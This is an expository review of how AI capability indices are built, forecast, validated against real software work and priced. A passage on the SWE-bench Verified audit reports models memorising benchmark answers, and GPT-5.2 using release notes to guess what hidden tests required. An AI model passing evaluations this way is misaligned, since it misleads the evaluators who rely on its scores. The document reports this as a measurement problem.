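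The data are a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026, which listed 548 *configurations*, each one model at one reasoning setting. Zhu kept the 13 benchmarks with scores for at least 60 models, and the configurations with scores on at least eight of those 13. The one benchmark that tested image understanding had sparse coverage, so Zhu set it aside for a secondary check. This left 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks.

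Four of the 12 benchmarks are economic. GDPval compares models' work on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests agents that work through a command line, and τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench test agents that use tools to deal with simulated customers. The other eight cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and instruction following. Only 96 configurations had a score on every benchmark, and all the main results are based on them.

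Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds in advance but deposited the plan afterwards, so the evidence for its timing is weaker than a public registration would provide. File records from Zhu's own working environment date the plan to 59 minutes before the data capture.

In the structural test, Zhu looked for a factor specific to the economic benchmarks and found none. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the noise threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, both before and after Zhu adjusted the scores for release date.

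The first factor held 74.5% of the *common variance*, the variation that the benchmarks share. Zhu calculated this figure from a version with three factors, although parallel analysis had rejected two of them, because a single factor would hold 100% by definition. The share rose to 90.2% with one row per model and to 94.5% with ranks instead of scores. One factor clearly dominates, but its exact share means little because it depends on the number of factors and how the data are prepared.

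The general factor correlates with release date, with an R-squared of 0.505. Adjusting for date reduced its share by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. Zhu's plan required a fall of at least 15 points, so Zhu reports that hypothesis as failed. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so 96 configurations are too few to determine how much of the general factor release date explains.

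When Zhu kept three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded substantially on one of them. So did Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers. The factor looks more like skill at agentic tasks than economic ability, though AA-Omniscience doesn't fit that description either.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using configurations that were not used to fit the prediction. Zhu refitted the factors each time without the hidden scores. The table gives the results averaged over the four economic benchmarks, with errors in standard deviations of the hidden scores.

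| Basis of the prediction | R-squared | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.459 | 0.741 |
| Mean of the other scores | 0.771 | 0.474 |
| First factor alone | 0.110 | 0.950 |
| Three factors | 0.808 | 0.433 |

Three factors together predicted better than the mean score, and the 95% interval for the difference in squared error excluded zero. In one sentence describing the method, Zhu gives the first factor alone as the baseline, but the reported gain is over the mean, which is much harder to beat because the first factor alone predicted very badly.

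The gain was positive for all four economic benchmarks, although on τ²-Bench it could be chance. The average gain was slightly larger for the other eight, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work. Part of the gain may come from flexible weights, because a prediction from three factors can give more weight to benchmarks that resemble the hidden one, while a mean weights them all equally. The other economic benchmarks also remained among the predictors. Zhu did not hide all four at once, so the results don't show whether the rest of the leaderboard can predict their scores.

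Each row of the table shows the most accurate of four learners. For both the mean and the three factors, this was *ridge regression*, a linear method that discourages large weights. Another linear method gave the three factors almost the same advantage over the mean. But with two *tree-based learners*, which make predictions by splitting the data at a series of yes-or-no thresholds, the three factors did worse than the mean on all four economic benchmarks. The tree-based learners were also less accurate than ridge regression when they used the mean, and 96 configurations may be too few to train them well on three inputs. These are reasons to prefer the linear result, but because the three factors' advantage depends on the learner, it is modest evidence for a second capability.

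The two tests can disagree without either being wrong. With so few configurations, parallel analysis can distinguish a second factor from noise only if its eigenvalue is above 1.57, but a much smaller pattern can still improve predictions. Finding only one factor with parallel analysis therefore doesn't show that the remaining differences between models are random.

### Models that depart from their score

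A *residual* is the gap between a model's result on a benchmark and the result its capability score predicts. If one number were enough to describe a model's capability, residuals would look like noise. Ho and colleagues found that residuals varied by developer on two benchmarks that their formula predicts badly. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude models such as Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini models such as 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimised its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks.

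Epoch AI found a related pattern with principal component analysis. The first component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The second was only borderline significant under parallel analysis. Agent tasks such as operating a computer had positive weights on it, while video, visual puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath had negative weights. Epoch AI named the second component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

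Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which will often belong to the same family, so this step may have sharpened the pattern. Epoch AI regards the component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The ten models at the two ends date from 2024 and 2025, so later releases may not follow the pattern.

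Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low capability score even though it is very capable in its own field.

On some tasks, models with higher capability scores do worse. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models with scores from 114 to 155 on Epoch AI's index to forecast quantities in a strategy game, such as a civilisation's population. The models gave five percentiles for each quantity, and the researchers scored the forecasts across the whole range of outcomes. The rank correlation between capability score and forecast quality was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02, 28 models).

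The researchers reproduced the reversal with artificial epidemics that grow exponentially and then collapse, where the correlation was −0.62. It was +0.61 with linear growth followed by a similar drop. Stronger models raised their 90th percentile to follow the exponential growth, so it was far above the outcome when growth stopped. The same reversal appeared in real data on COVID-19 cases, house prices before the 2008 crash, hyperinflation and measles, but not in data on influenza, whose epidemics overshoot less.

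The choice of scoring rule matters greatly. Suppose a model's 90th percentile is a million cases and the outcome is 2,000. If the question is whether cases will exceed 5,000, the penalty can't be more than 1, however wild the forecast. Under a rule that covers the whole range, the penalty grows with the distance between the forecast and the outcome. When Merrill and colleagues scored yes-or-no questions about the strategy game, the correlation with capability was +0.45.

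A lack of knowledge does not always explain the reversal. When the researchers told the models that the numbers were COVID-19 cases and named the country, stronger models did better again. For hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference, although the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 separate checks. Epoch AI's formula assumes that expected scores rise with capability on every benchmark, so no value of the index can describe a task like this.

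### Scores with several dimensions

A multidimensional index gives each model several abilities and each benchmark a weight for each of them. With $K$ abilities, the formula that Jo and Wilson give for single questions becomes, for a whole benchmark,

$$\text{expected score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(a_{b1}\theta_{m1}+\dots+a_{bK}\theta_{mK}-d_b\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's abilities, $a$ for the benchmark's weights and $d_b$ for its difficulty.

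Suppose model A has an ability of 2 in coding and 0 in vision, and model B has the reverse. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and weights of 1 for coding and 0 for vision, A's expected score is 73% and B's is 27%. If the weights are swapped to make a vision benchmark, A's expected score is 27% and B's is 73%. A single index fitted to both benchmarks would rate the models as equal and predict 50% for each model on each benchmark, so every prediction would be off by 23 percentage points.

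The formula lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, which isn't always realistic. An agent that can't read a screen won't finish a task in a graphical program, however well it codes. Jo and Wilson describe other models from educational testing, some in which a question requires every relevant skill and others in which any one skill is enough. An evaluator has to choose one of these models before fitting it to the data.

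The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of abilities assumed. For $K$ abilities, $M$ models and $B$ benchmarks, there are $MK+B(K+1)$ values to estimate, minus $K(K+1)$ that are arbitrary choices of scale and direction. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. With one ability, there are 253 unknowns and about five scores for each. With four, there are 886 unknowns and only 1.5 scores for each. Keeping the original ratio would require about 4,600 scores, or 68% of all possible model-benchmark pairs instead of the 19% they had. This is only a rough guide, since some scores may be far more informative than others.

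A proposal from late summer 2026 would extend Epoch AI's index to four axes and place people on the same scale as models. Most people solve abstract puzzles easily but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single axis can't account for both patterns. The four axes that emerged cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests, and they predicted held-out scores much better than one axis did.

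But only 6% of the table behind the proposal is filled in. The average test-taker has about six scores, from which the method has to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes. The researchers obtained one consistent set only by requiring that experts be at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and by favoring solutions that placed each new release in a model family above the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently enough to shift, by years, some forecasts of when models will overtake them.

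The second assumption is a problem for forecasting. When a new model has few scores, the index will tend to show progress because the method assumes it. No frontier model has been tested on the benchmarks that define the axis for older tests, so current models' positions on that axis come from assumptions. Running those benchmarks on current models would replace the assumptions with data.

Evaluators can avoid much of this by publishing individual benchmark scores beside a single index, as Artificial Analysis does. Zhu recommends separate columns because they contain predictive information that the mean loses. Zhu also suggests that buyers compare models released at about the same time, so that the general trend doesn't determine the ranking.

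## Testing forecasts on later models and real work

An index that measures several abilities will nearly always fit past scores better than an index that measures one. To find out whether it also forecasts better, researchers have to wait for new models, or leave some existing models out of the fit and predict their scores.

To test a metric fairly, a forecaster first fixes its definition, including its list of benchmarks and the fitting method. She then uses only models released before a chosen cut-off date to predict how later models will perform on a task that wasn't used to build the metric. She compares her error with that of a simpler forecast, which ignores the metric and extrapolates past scores on the task over time. Scores on most AI benchmarks rise with time, so the metric improves the forecast only if its error is smaller than the simpler forecast's.

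### How later information leaks in

Many researchers hold out models at random instead, as Ho and colleagues did when they converted capability scores to hours. The fitting data then include models released after the held-out ones.

Epoch AI's September 2026 scores show how much it can help to use models released after the one being predicted. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the ECI of OpenAI's o1, which came out in December 2024 and scored 142.7. A line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0 in June 2024) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6 in March 2025) gives 139.3 for o1's release date, which is 3.4 points too low. If she can use only models released by June 2024, a line from the first GPT-4 (126.2 in March 2023) through Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives 131.5, which is 11.2 points too low. The first method looks better because Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so the forecaster didn't have to foresee that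 such models would arrive.

Even the second calculation isn't a strict test, because Epoch AI has refitted these old scores using later results. A strict test would rebuild the index using only the benchmark results available in June 2024.

Choosing a method can also leak information, as when Bhagia and colleagues compared versions of their method by each version's prediction errors on the same two target models.

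### Six routes to a benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) come close to the fair test in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They took 38 models with results on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following, and sorted them by release date into four equal groups. They then predicted each group after the first using curves fitted to all the earlier groups.

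Each forecasting method started from either a model's release date or its training compute. The direct methods fitted an S-shaped curve relating that input to the benchmark score. The others first used a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. One measure was the first principal component of benchmark scores, recalculated for each test to exclude the target benchmark and any later models. The other was the model's Elo rating, which Chatbot Arena calculates from users' votes the way chess ratings are calculated from games.

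The table gives the *root-mean-square error* in percentage points. This is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large misses extra weight. The table covers only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. On the compute routes, frontier models are those that no model with less compute had beaten.

| Route | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
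|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using the principal component as an intermediate step cut the error of the date-only forecast by about a third. This is some of the most direct evidence that a capability score can improve a forecast, because the test used later models, a benchmark that wasn't part of the score, and a date baseline. But using Elo as an intermediate step between compute and the benchmark was much worse than using compute alone. Krajewski and colleagues found much the same when the intermediate step was loss.

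The sample is small because few models ever reach the frontier, so a four-point difference could be partly luck. Some of the test windows were only two months long. The backtest therefore can't show which route would be best for forecasting a year or more ahead.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for agents in February 2025. They used release date to predict Elo, and Elo to predict agent performance, because developers rarely disclose the compute used to train their best models and many of those models lack a full set of benchmark results.

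Each forecast depends on *elicitation*, the effort put into getting the best performance out of a model. For the low-elicitation forecasts, the researchers ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. For the high-elicitation forecasts, they added the best results from public leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
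| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | no forecast |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a best score of 80.9% on that benchmark in late February, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The forecast of 87% was therefore about 6 points too high. That is a respectable result for a forecast made eleven months ahead, and the error is smaller than was typical in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might instead be too low, because they hadn't allowed for models that reason at length before answering.

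Leaderboard scores are not a fair test of the low-elicitation forecast, because they come from scaffolds that people have tuned for the benchmark. A fair comparison would run the models of January 2026 in the original simple scaffold.

### Checking the capability trend

Epoch AI's later scores are also a check on the trend of 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues reported. That trend is very roughly 13 ECI points a year, with an interval of about 11 to 16.

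GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so growth of 13 points a year would give a score of 161 in early June 2026. Claude Fable 5 came out that month and scored 162.5, so the forecast was slightly low but well within the uncertainty of that score. Actual growth over those ten months was nearly 15 points a year. Epoch AI's own figure of 14 points a year is a weaker check, because about two thirds of the period it covers came before the paper.

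A straight-line forecast is least accurate when the pace of progress changes. Ho and colleagues chose September 2024 for their backtest because it was close to the worst possible moment, just as the first reasoning models arrived. Every model that later advanced their frontier was a reasoning model. They describe their forecast's shortfall as slight, but a line through only GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have fallen much further behind, as the o1 example shows. The error depends heavily on which earlier models the forecaster includes.

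The trend forecasts index scores from release dates. Its success shows that the index kept growing at about the expected rate. Finding out whether a score of 162 predicts success on a task outside the index requires a separate test, using a task the index has never included.

### Faulty benchmarks

A forecast can also miss because the benchmark is flawed. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real repairs to open-source Python software, and a model solves a problem if its repair passes hidden tests. OpenAI had already paid for a clean-up in 2024, in which three experts reviewed each candidate problem.

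In its 2026 audit, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

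If no model could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Pimpale and colleagues' S-curve had a ceiling of 100%, so assuming that every problem was solvable may explain part of their overestimate.

However, models can pass a faulty test if they have seen the answer. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it used release notes to guess a setting that the hidden tests required. Nobody knows the net effect on the 80.9%, since faulty tests lower scores but memorised answers raise them.

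OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation later that year. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

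Meanwhile, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 passes came from broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. A forecaster who extrapolated this rise would be predicting a mixture of coding ability and success on faulty tests.

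Forecasts are also harder to test when a benchmark is corrected after they are made. In June 2026 Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected version of the benchmark's top tier with 43 problems. It was part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of its newest flagship model, reports a score of 98% on the corrected tier. Someone who had forecast a score on the original problems couldn't compare the forecast directly with this result. Epoch AI would first have to rescore the older models on the corrected problems so that the forecaster could refit the curve.

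### One model, two scores

Even with sound problems, a model's score depends on the scaffold, which benchmark organisers often call a *harness*. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model:

| Harness | What the model keeps between requests | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
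| Standard | Notes it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than how long the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points higher than on the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. On the games Astra solved under both, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens.

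Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from a different one. Astra leads Sol by 55 points on the Standard harness, and the change of harness accounts for the other 37. Sol would probably have gained from the change too. In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the reasoning and condensing long conversations roughly tripled its scores.

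The Standard result is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter result is closer to what a customer using OpenAI's own tools could get. A forecaster has to choose between them in advance. Otherwise, a forecast of 65% on ARC-AGI-3 that didn't name a harness could be judged almost exactly right or 35 points too low, depending on which result was used.

Pimpale and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by making separate forecasts for their simple scaffold and the best public one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the public one. They forecast that scores would reach 90% in January 2028 with the simple scaffold and in March 2026 with the public one.

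### From benchmarks to finished software

Governments and employers care about benchmarks mostly because they hope the scores predict useful work. This is easiest to check in software, because developers leave detailed records. They save small changes as *commits*, then bundle them into a *pull request* for colleagues to review and merge into the product. A *release* is a finished version for users.

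*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025: to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limits on its developers' use of AI tools. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI use explains only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with the output of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46 at April 2026 usage levels. When the effect was treated as a single average step at adoption, the estimated increase ranged from 14% to about 45% depending on the statistical method, and the lowest estimates were not clearly different from zero.

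The researchers also tried to measure the effect of better models. Anthropic released three during the study, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, whose ECI scores rise from 147 to 155. Output rose over the same months, but so did AI use. Monthly spending on Claude Code, one of the main tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. When the researchers added a fake model release, dated August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Capability scores and pull requests at this company would correlate strongly, but the correlation would be very weak evidence that the scores predict output.

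The share of pull requests that a human reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A growing proportion of the human reviews were approvals without comment. Developers reversed merged changes at about the same rate as before, which is evidence against a collapse in quality, but the study didn't measure the value of the extra code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review. A merged pull request may therefore have been checked less in 2026 than in 2024.

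Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied both the code written and the software released by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year may have been using it privately. For all three generations of tools combined, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

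Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work that AI doesn't speed up, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights on the two, chosen here for simplicity, the relationship at one stage is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

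where $X$ is the output from the previous stage, $H$ is human effort and $Y$ is the result. The exponent comes from $1-1/0.25=-3$. If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1, doubling $X$ raises $Y$ by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of $X$ raises it by only 26%.

Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps on four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and measured use by ratings or downloads. The number of new apps rose on three of the four, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

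### Outcomes that could validate a metric

These results don't show that capability scores are wrong, because a model can get much better at programming while the number of people looking for a new app stays the same. Downloads are a reasonable target for forecasting economic effects, but a poor test of a capability metric, because they depend on too many other things. Commits are closer to the model's own work, but they are easy to produce in large numbers and may have little value.

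The number of assignments completed to a fixed standard would be a better measure. An employer could assign real tasks at random to different models, keeping the tools the same and using developers who already know them. Experience matters, as developers in He and colleagues' study produced 1.5 times as many pull requests three months after adopting AI and twice as many after nine months. The codebase must also be the same, because adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance.

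Reviewers who didn't know which model had done the work would then judge all of it by the same standard. The employer would record how many assignments passed and how much human time each one took, including corrections. This design would remove most of the effects of adoption, review and workflow, but the results would apply only to that employer's kind of work.

Forecasts from the index still need to beat forecasts from release date alone, and pairs of models released close together with different scores would make the two easy to compare. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came out one day apart in July 2026, with scores of 153.9 and 161.1. Release date alone predicts almost no difference in how much work they will complete, while the index predicts that Sol will complete noticeably more.

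## What broad evaluations cost

An employer who tried out several models on real assignments would have to pay for every assignment. Benchmark evaluators face the same problem on a larger scale, because they pay for each rollout, each grade and each new task:

$$\text{cost}=\underbrace{W+H}_{\text{once}}+\underbrace{M\times N\times k\times(T\,p+G+E)}_{\text{every round of testing}}$$

$W$ is the cost of writing the tasks, and $H$ is the cost of having people attempt them for comparison. The other costs recur whenever new models come out. $M$ is the number of models, $N$ the number of tasks, and $k$ the number of attempts at each task. Every attempt uses $T$ tokens at an average price $p$, costs $G$ to grade, and needs a computing environment that costs $E$. If evaluators run one model in two scaffolds or at two reasoning settings, it counts as two models.

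### Tokens and graders

*CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on construction-company finance, is an example of a small evaluation. Over forty tasks with five attempts each, the model reads about 9.9 million input tokens and writes 0.3 million output tokens. This costs about $57 at the list price of Claude Opus 4.8 and less than $3 for open-weight models.

Agents read far more than they write because the scaffold sends the whole history again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the history reaches 50,000 tokens after 50 steps, and the model has read about 1.3 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens read. Providers cache text they have just processed and charge less when the model reads it again, so the bill rises less steeply than the token count. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of computer use, includes caching fees and discounts in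 its cost estimates because they make a substantial difference. Other estimates leave them out, so two published costs for similar runs may not be comparable.

Grading costs almost nothing when software can check the answer, but grading with a model can cost more than running the agent. PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an attempt at one paper cost about $400 in model fees. Grading it cost $66 with a cheap model as judge and would have cost about $830 with OpenAI's o1.

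### Writing tasks and timing people

Writing tasks is cheap if models do most of it. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research a question and write a report, spent $1,611 on model calls to build its 144 tasks. Running Claude Opus 5 on all of them cost $261, so seven runs would cost more than building the tasks. But the $1,611 excludes human labour and covers only the 48 topics that the researchers kept, out of 240 they had started on. If the other 192 each cost as much to prepare, they added about $6,400.

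Harder tasks need experts to write and check them. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write proofs of advanced mathematics in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Specialists with at least a PhD-level background wrote the 341 theorem statements, and a second expert reviewed each one.

Evaluators who want to follow progress over several years also have to pay the task-writing cost $W$ repeatedly, because models saturate old benchmarks and developers train on leaked ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues from economics rather than measurement that replacements get more expensive as models improve, since only a few people can write questions that the best models fail, and money can't quickly increase their number.

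Human baselines can cost more than the AI runs. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research tasks, includes 71 attempts by human experts at up to eight hours each. That is up to 568 hours of work, or about $57,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The computing hardware for one AI pass costs $140 to $840, according to Hugging Face's figures.

The cost of a baseline is proportional to the length of the task. Timing three successful people on each of 100 tasks that take 16 hours would use 4,800 paid hours, or $480,000 at the same rate, not counting pay for anyone who failed. This helps explain why METR has timed people on so few of its longest tasks. If time horizons double every four months, the tasks needed to test the best models become eight times as long in a year, and eight times as expensive to time.

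### One pass for $40,000

The best public cost figures for agent tests come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL). Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000, or $1.84 a rollout.

Few rollouts cost close to the average. One pass through the cheapest benchmark cost $13 on average, and one through the most expensive, a set of web-browsing tasks called Online Mind2Web, cost more than $450. The models' prices varied even more. For a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 as input and $75 as output, compared with $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

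The $40,000 total would have been much higher if Kapoor and colleagues had tested every model on every benchmark. They skipped Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined. The study also left out some other combinations of model and benchmark and ran others in two scaffolds or at two reasoning settings, so Hugging Face is not quite right to describe the $40,000 as the price of 81 combinations with one run each. By the time Ndzomga (2026) counted the runs for *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, the leaderboard had grown to 242 runs, which cost about $46,000 in total, or $190 each.

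Most of HAL's results come from a single run, and Kapoor and colleagues say they could not afford more. Hugging Face points out that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000.

The formula leaves out labour and wasted runs. Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week. The HAL team also paid for customer-service runs and then discarded them, because the scaffold's examples turned out to include test questions. One provider replaced the model behind a DeepSeek service without changing the name, so runs from before and after the switch weren't comparable.

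### The price of precision

A leaderboard often separates neighbouring models by 2 or 3 percentage points. Suppose an evaluator wants a 95% margin of error of $m$ on the difference between two models that both succeed at a rate near $p$. If each model attempts its own random sample of independent tasks, the number of tasks needed for each is

$$n=\frac{2\times1.96^2\times p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

With $p=0.5$ and a margin of 2 points ($m=0.02$), an evaluation needs about 4,800 tasks, or about $8,800 per model at HAL's average cost. A margin of 1 point needs four times as many tasks and costs about $35,000 per model. Eight of HAL's nine benchmarks have only 1,084 tasks combined. On HAL's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the margin is about 20 points.

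Comparing two models usually takes fewer tasks if both are given the same ones, because they tend to fail on the same tasks. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, half as many tasks are enough. The overlap can be even stronger. When Arnal and colleagues compared nine models in pairs, the lower-scoring model in a typical pair solved only two tasks that the other missed.

Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones. The variance of a model's average score, as an estimate of its success rate on tasks of that kind, is

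$$\frac{1}{n}\left(B+\frac{V}{k}\right)$$

$B$ measures how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task, and $V$ measures how much its results vary when it repeats the same task. Running more attempts per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

GPT-5 always solved about a third of the METR tasks close to its horizon and never solved about another third. If its chance on the remaining third was 50%, $B$ is 0.167 and $V$ is 0.083. Making eight attempts at every task instead of one would then reduce the margin of error by 16%, while spreading the same number of rollouts over eight times as many tasks would reduce it by 65%. Most of the extra $280,000 for a repeated HAL would therefore buy little information about how the models do on new tasks.

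In some tests, results hardly vary between runs. Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times each on 72 of their problems, and each model got the same result all three times on 69. OSWorld, an earlier computer-use benchmark, relied on single runs. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests this was because a run can cost thousands of dollars and an average over more than 300 tasks was unlikely to change much.

Repeated runs are worth paying for when an evaluation is meant to measure reliability. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on business tasks, running each task 20 times. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest per successful attempt, at about 13 cents. But when the researchers divided each model's total cost by the number of tasks it completed all 20 times, GPT-5.4 was cheapest at $6.80 and Sol came third. A company that needs the same job done correctly every day would care more about the second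 ranking, which can't be calculated from single runs.

### From questions to research projects

Hugging Face compares the cost of running one model or agent through several kinds of test. The examples have different dates, so the cost differences in the table reflect both price changes and differences between the tests.

| Benchmark | Models behind the figures | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
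|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Models of 2022 | Answering questions in 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 in model fees |
| GAIA | Models on the HAL leaderboard | 165 questions that need web search and other tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | o1-preview | 75 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | o1 | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

The total costs overlap, but the cost per task rises steeply, from at most $17 on GAIA to about $73 on MLE-bench and $475 on PaperBench. Designers keep the totals down by including fewer tasks, which makes the scores less precise. The cost of tests that involve training models also depends less on token prices. MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU-hours, which account for about half of its cost.

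Costs from 2026 are higher for the hardest agent tests. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports costs for three frontier models, collected in June from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that runs every model in the same scaffold. One pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, or less than $2 a task. SWE-bench Multimodal, with 517 tasks, cost between $641 and $2,270. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive of the three on SWE-bench Verified and the cheapest on the multimodal version, so a price list alone isn't enough to predict the cost of an evaluation.

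Cui, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *EarthVerse*, report that running a model on 405 investigations of natural disasters cost from $43 to $3,272. The upper figures are probably too high, because they equal the total number of tokens multiplied by a single price, apparently that of output, although most of the tokens are input. In one set of GPT-5.5 runs, about 95% of the tokens were input. If input costs a fifth as much as output, as it did for Opus 4.1, such runs would actually cost about a quarter of what this method gives.

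Arnal and colleagues spent $125,606 on *AutoformBench*, running nine models once on each problem. That is about $41 a rollout, or 22 times HAL's average. Failed runs accounted for 61.8% of the money, because an agent that can't find a proof may keep trying until it reaches the $200 limit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long command-line jobs, cost about $48 a task on average, and most of the spending also went to tasks that the models didn't solve. This is a problem for forecasters, because the benchmarks that are still useful to them are the ones where models fail.

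Because failed attempts are expensive, it is also important to know what a published cost includes. *h1* (2026), a study of automated theorem proving, found that some published costs are totals for a whole campaign, some are averages over all problems, and others are averages over solved problems only. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks but also had the highest cost per solved task, at $838. The lowest was $19, for Hunyuan hy4.

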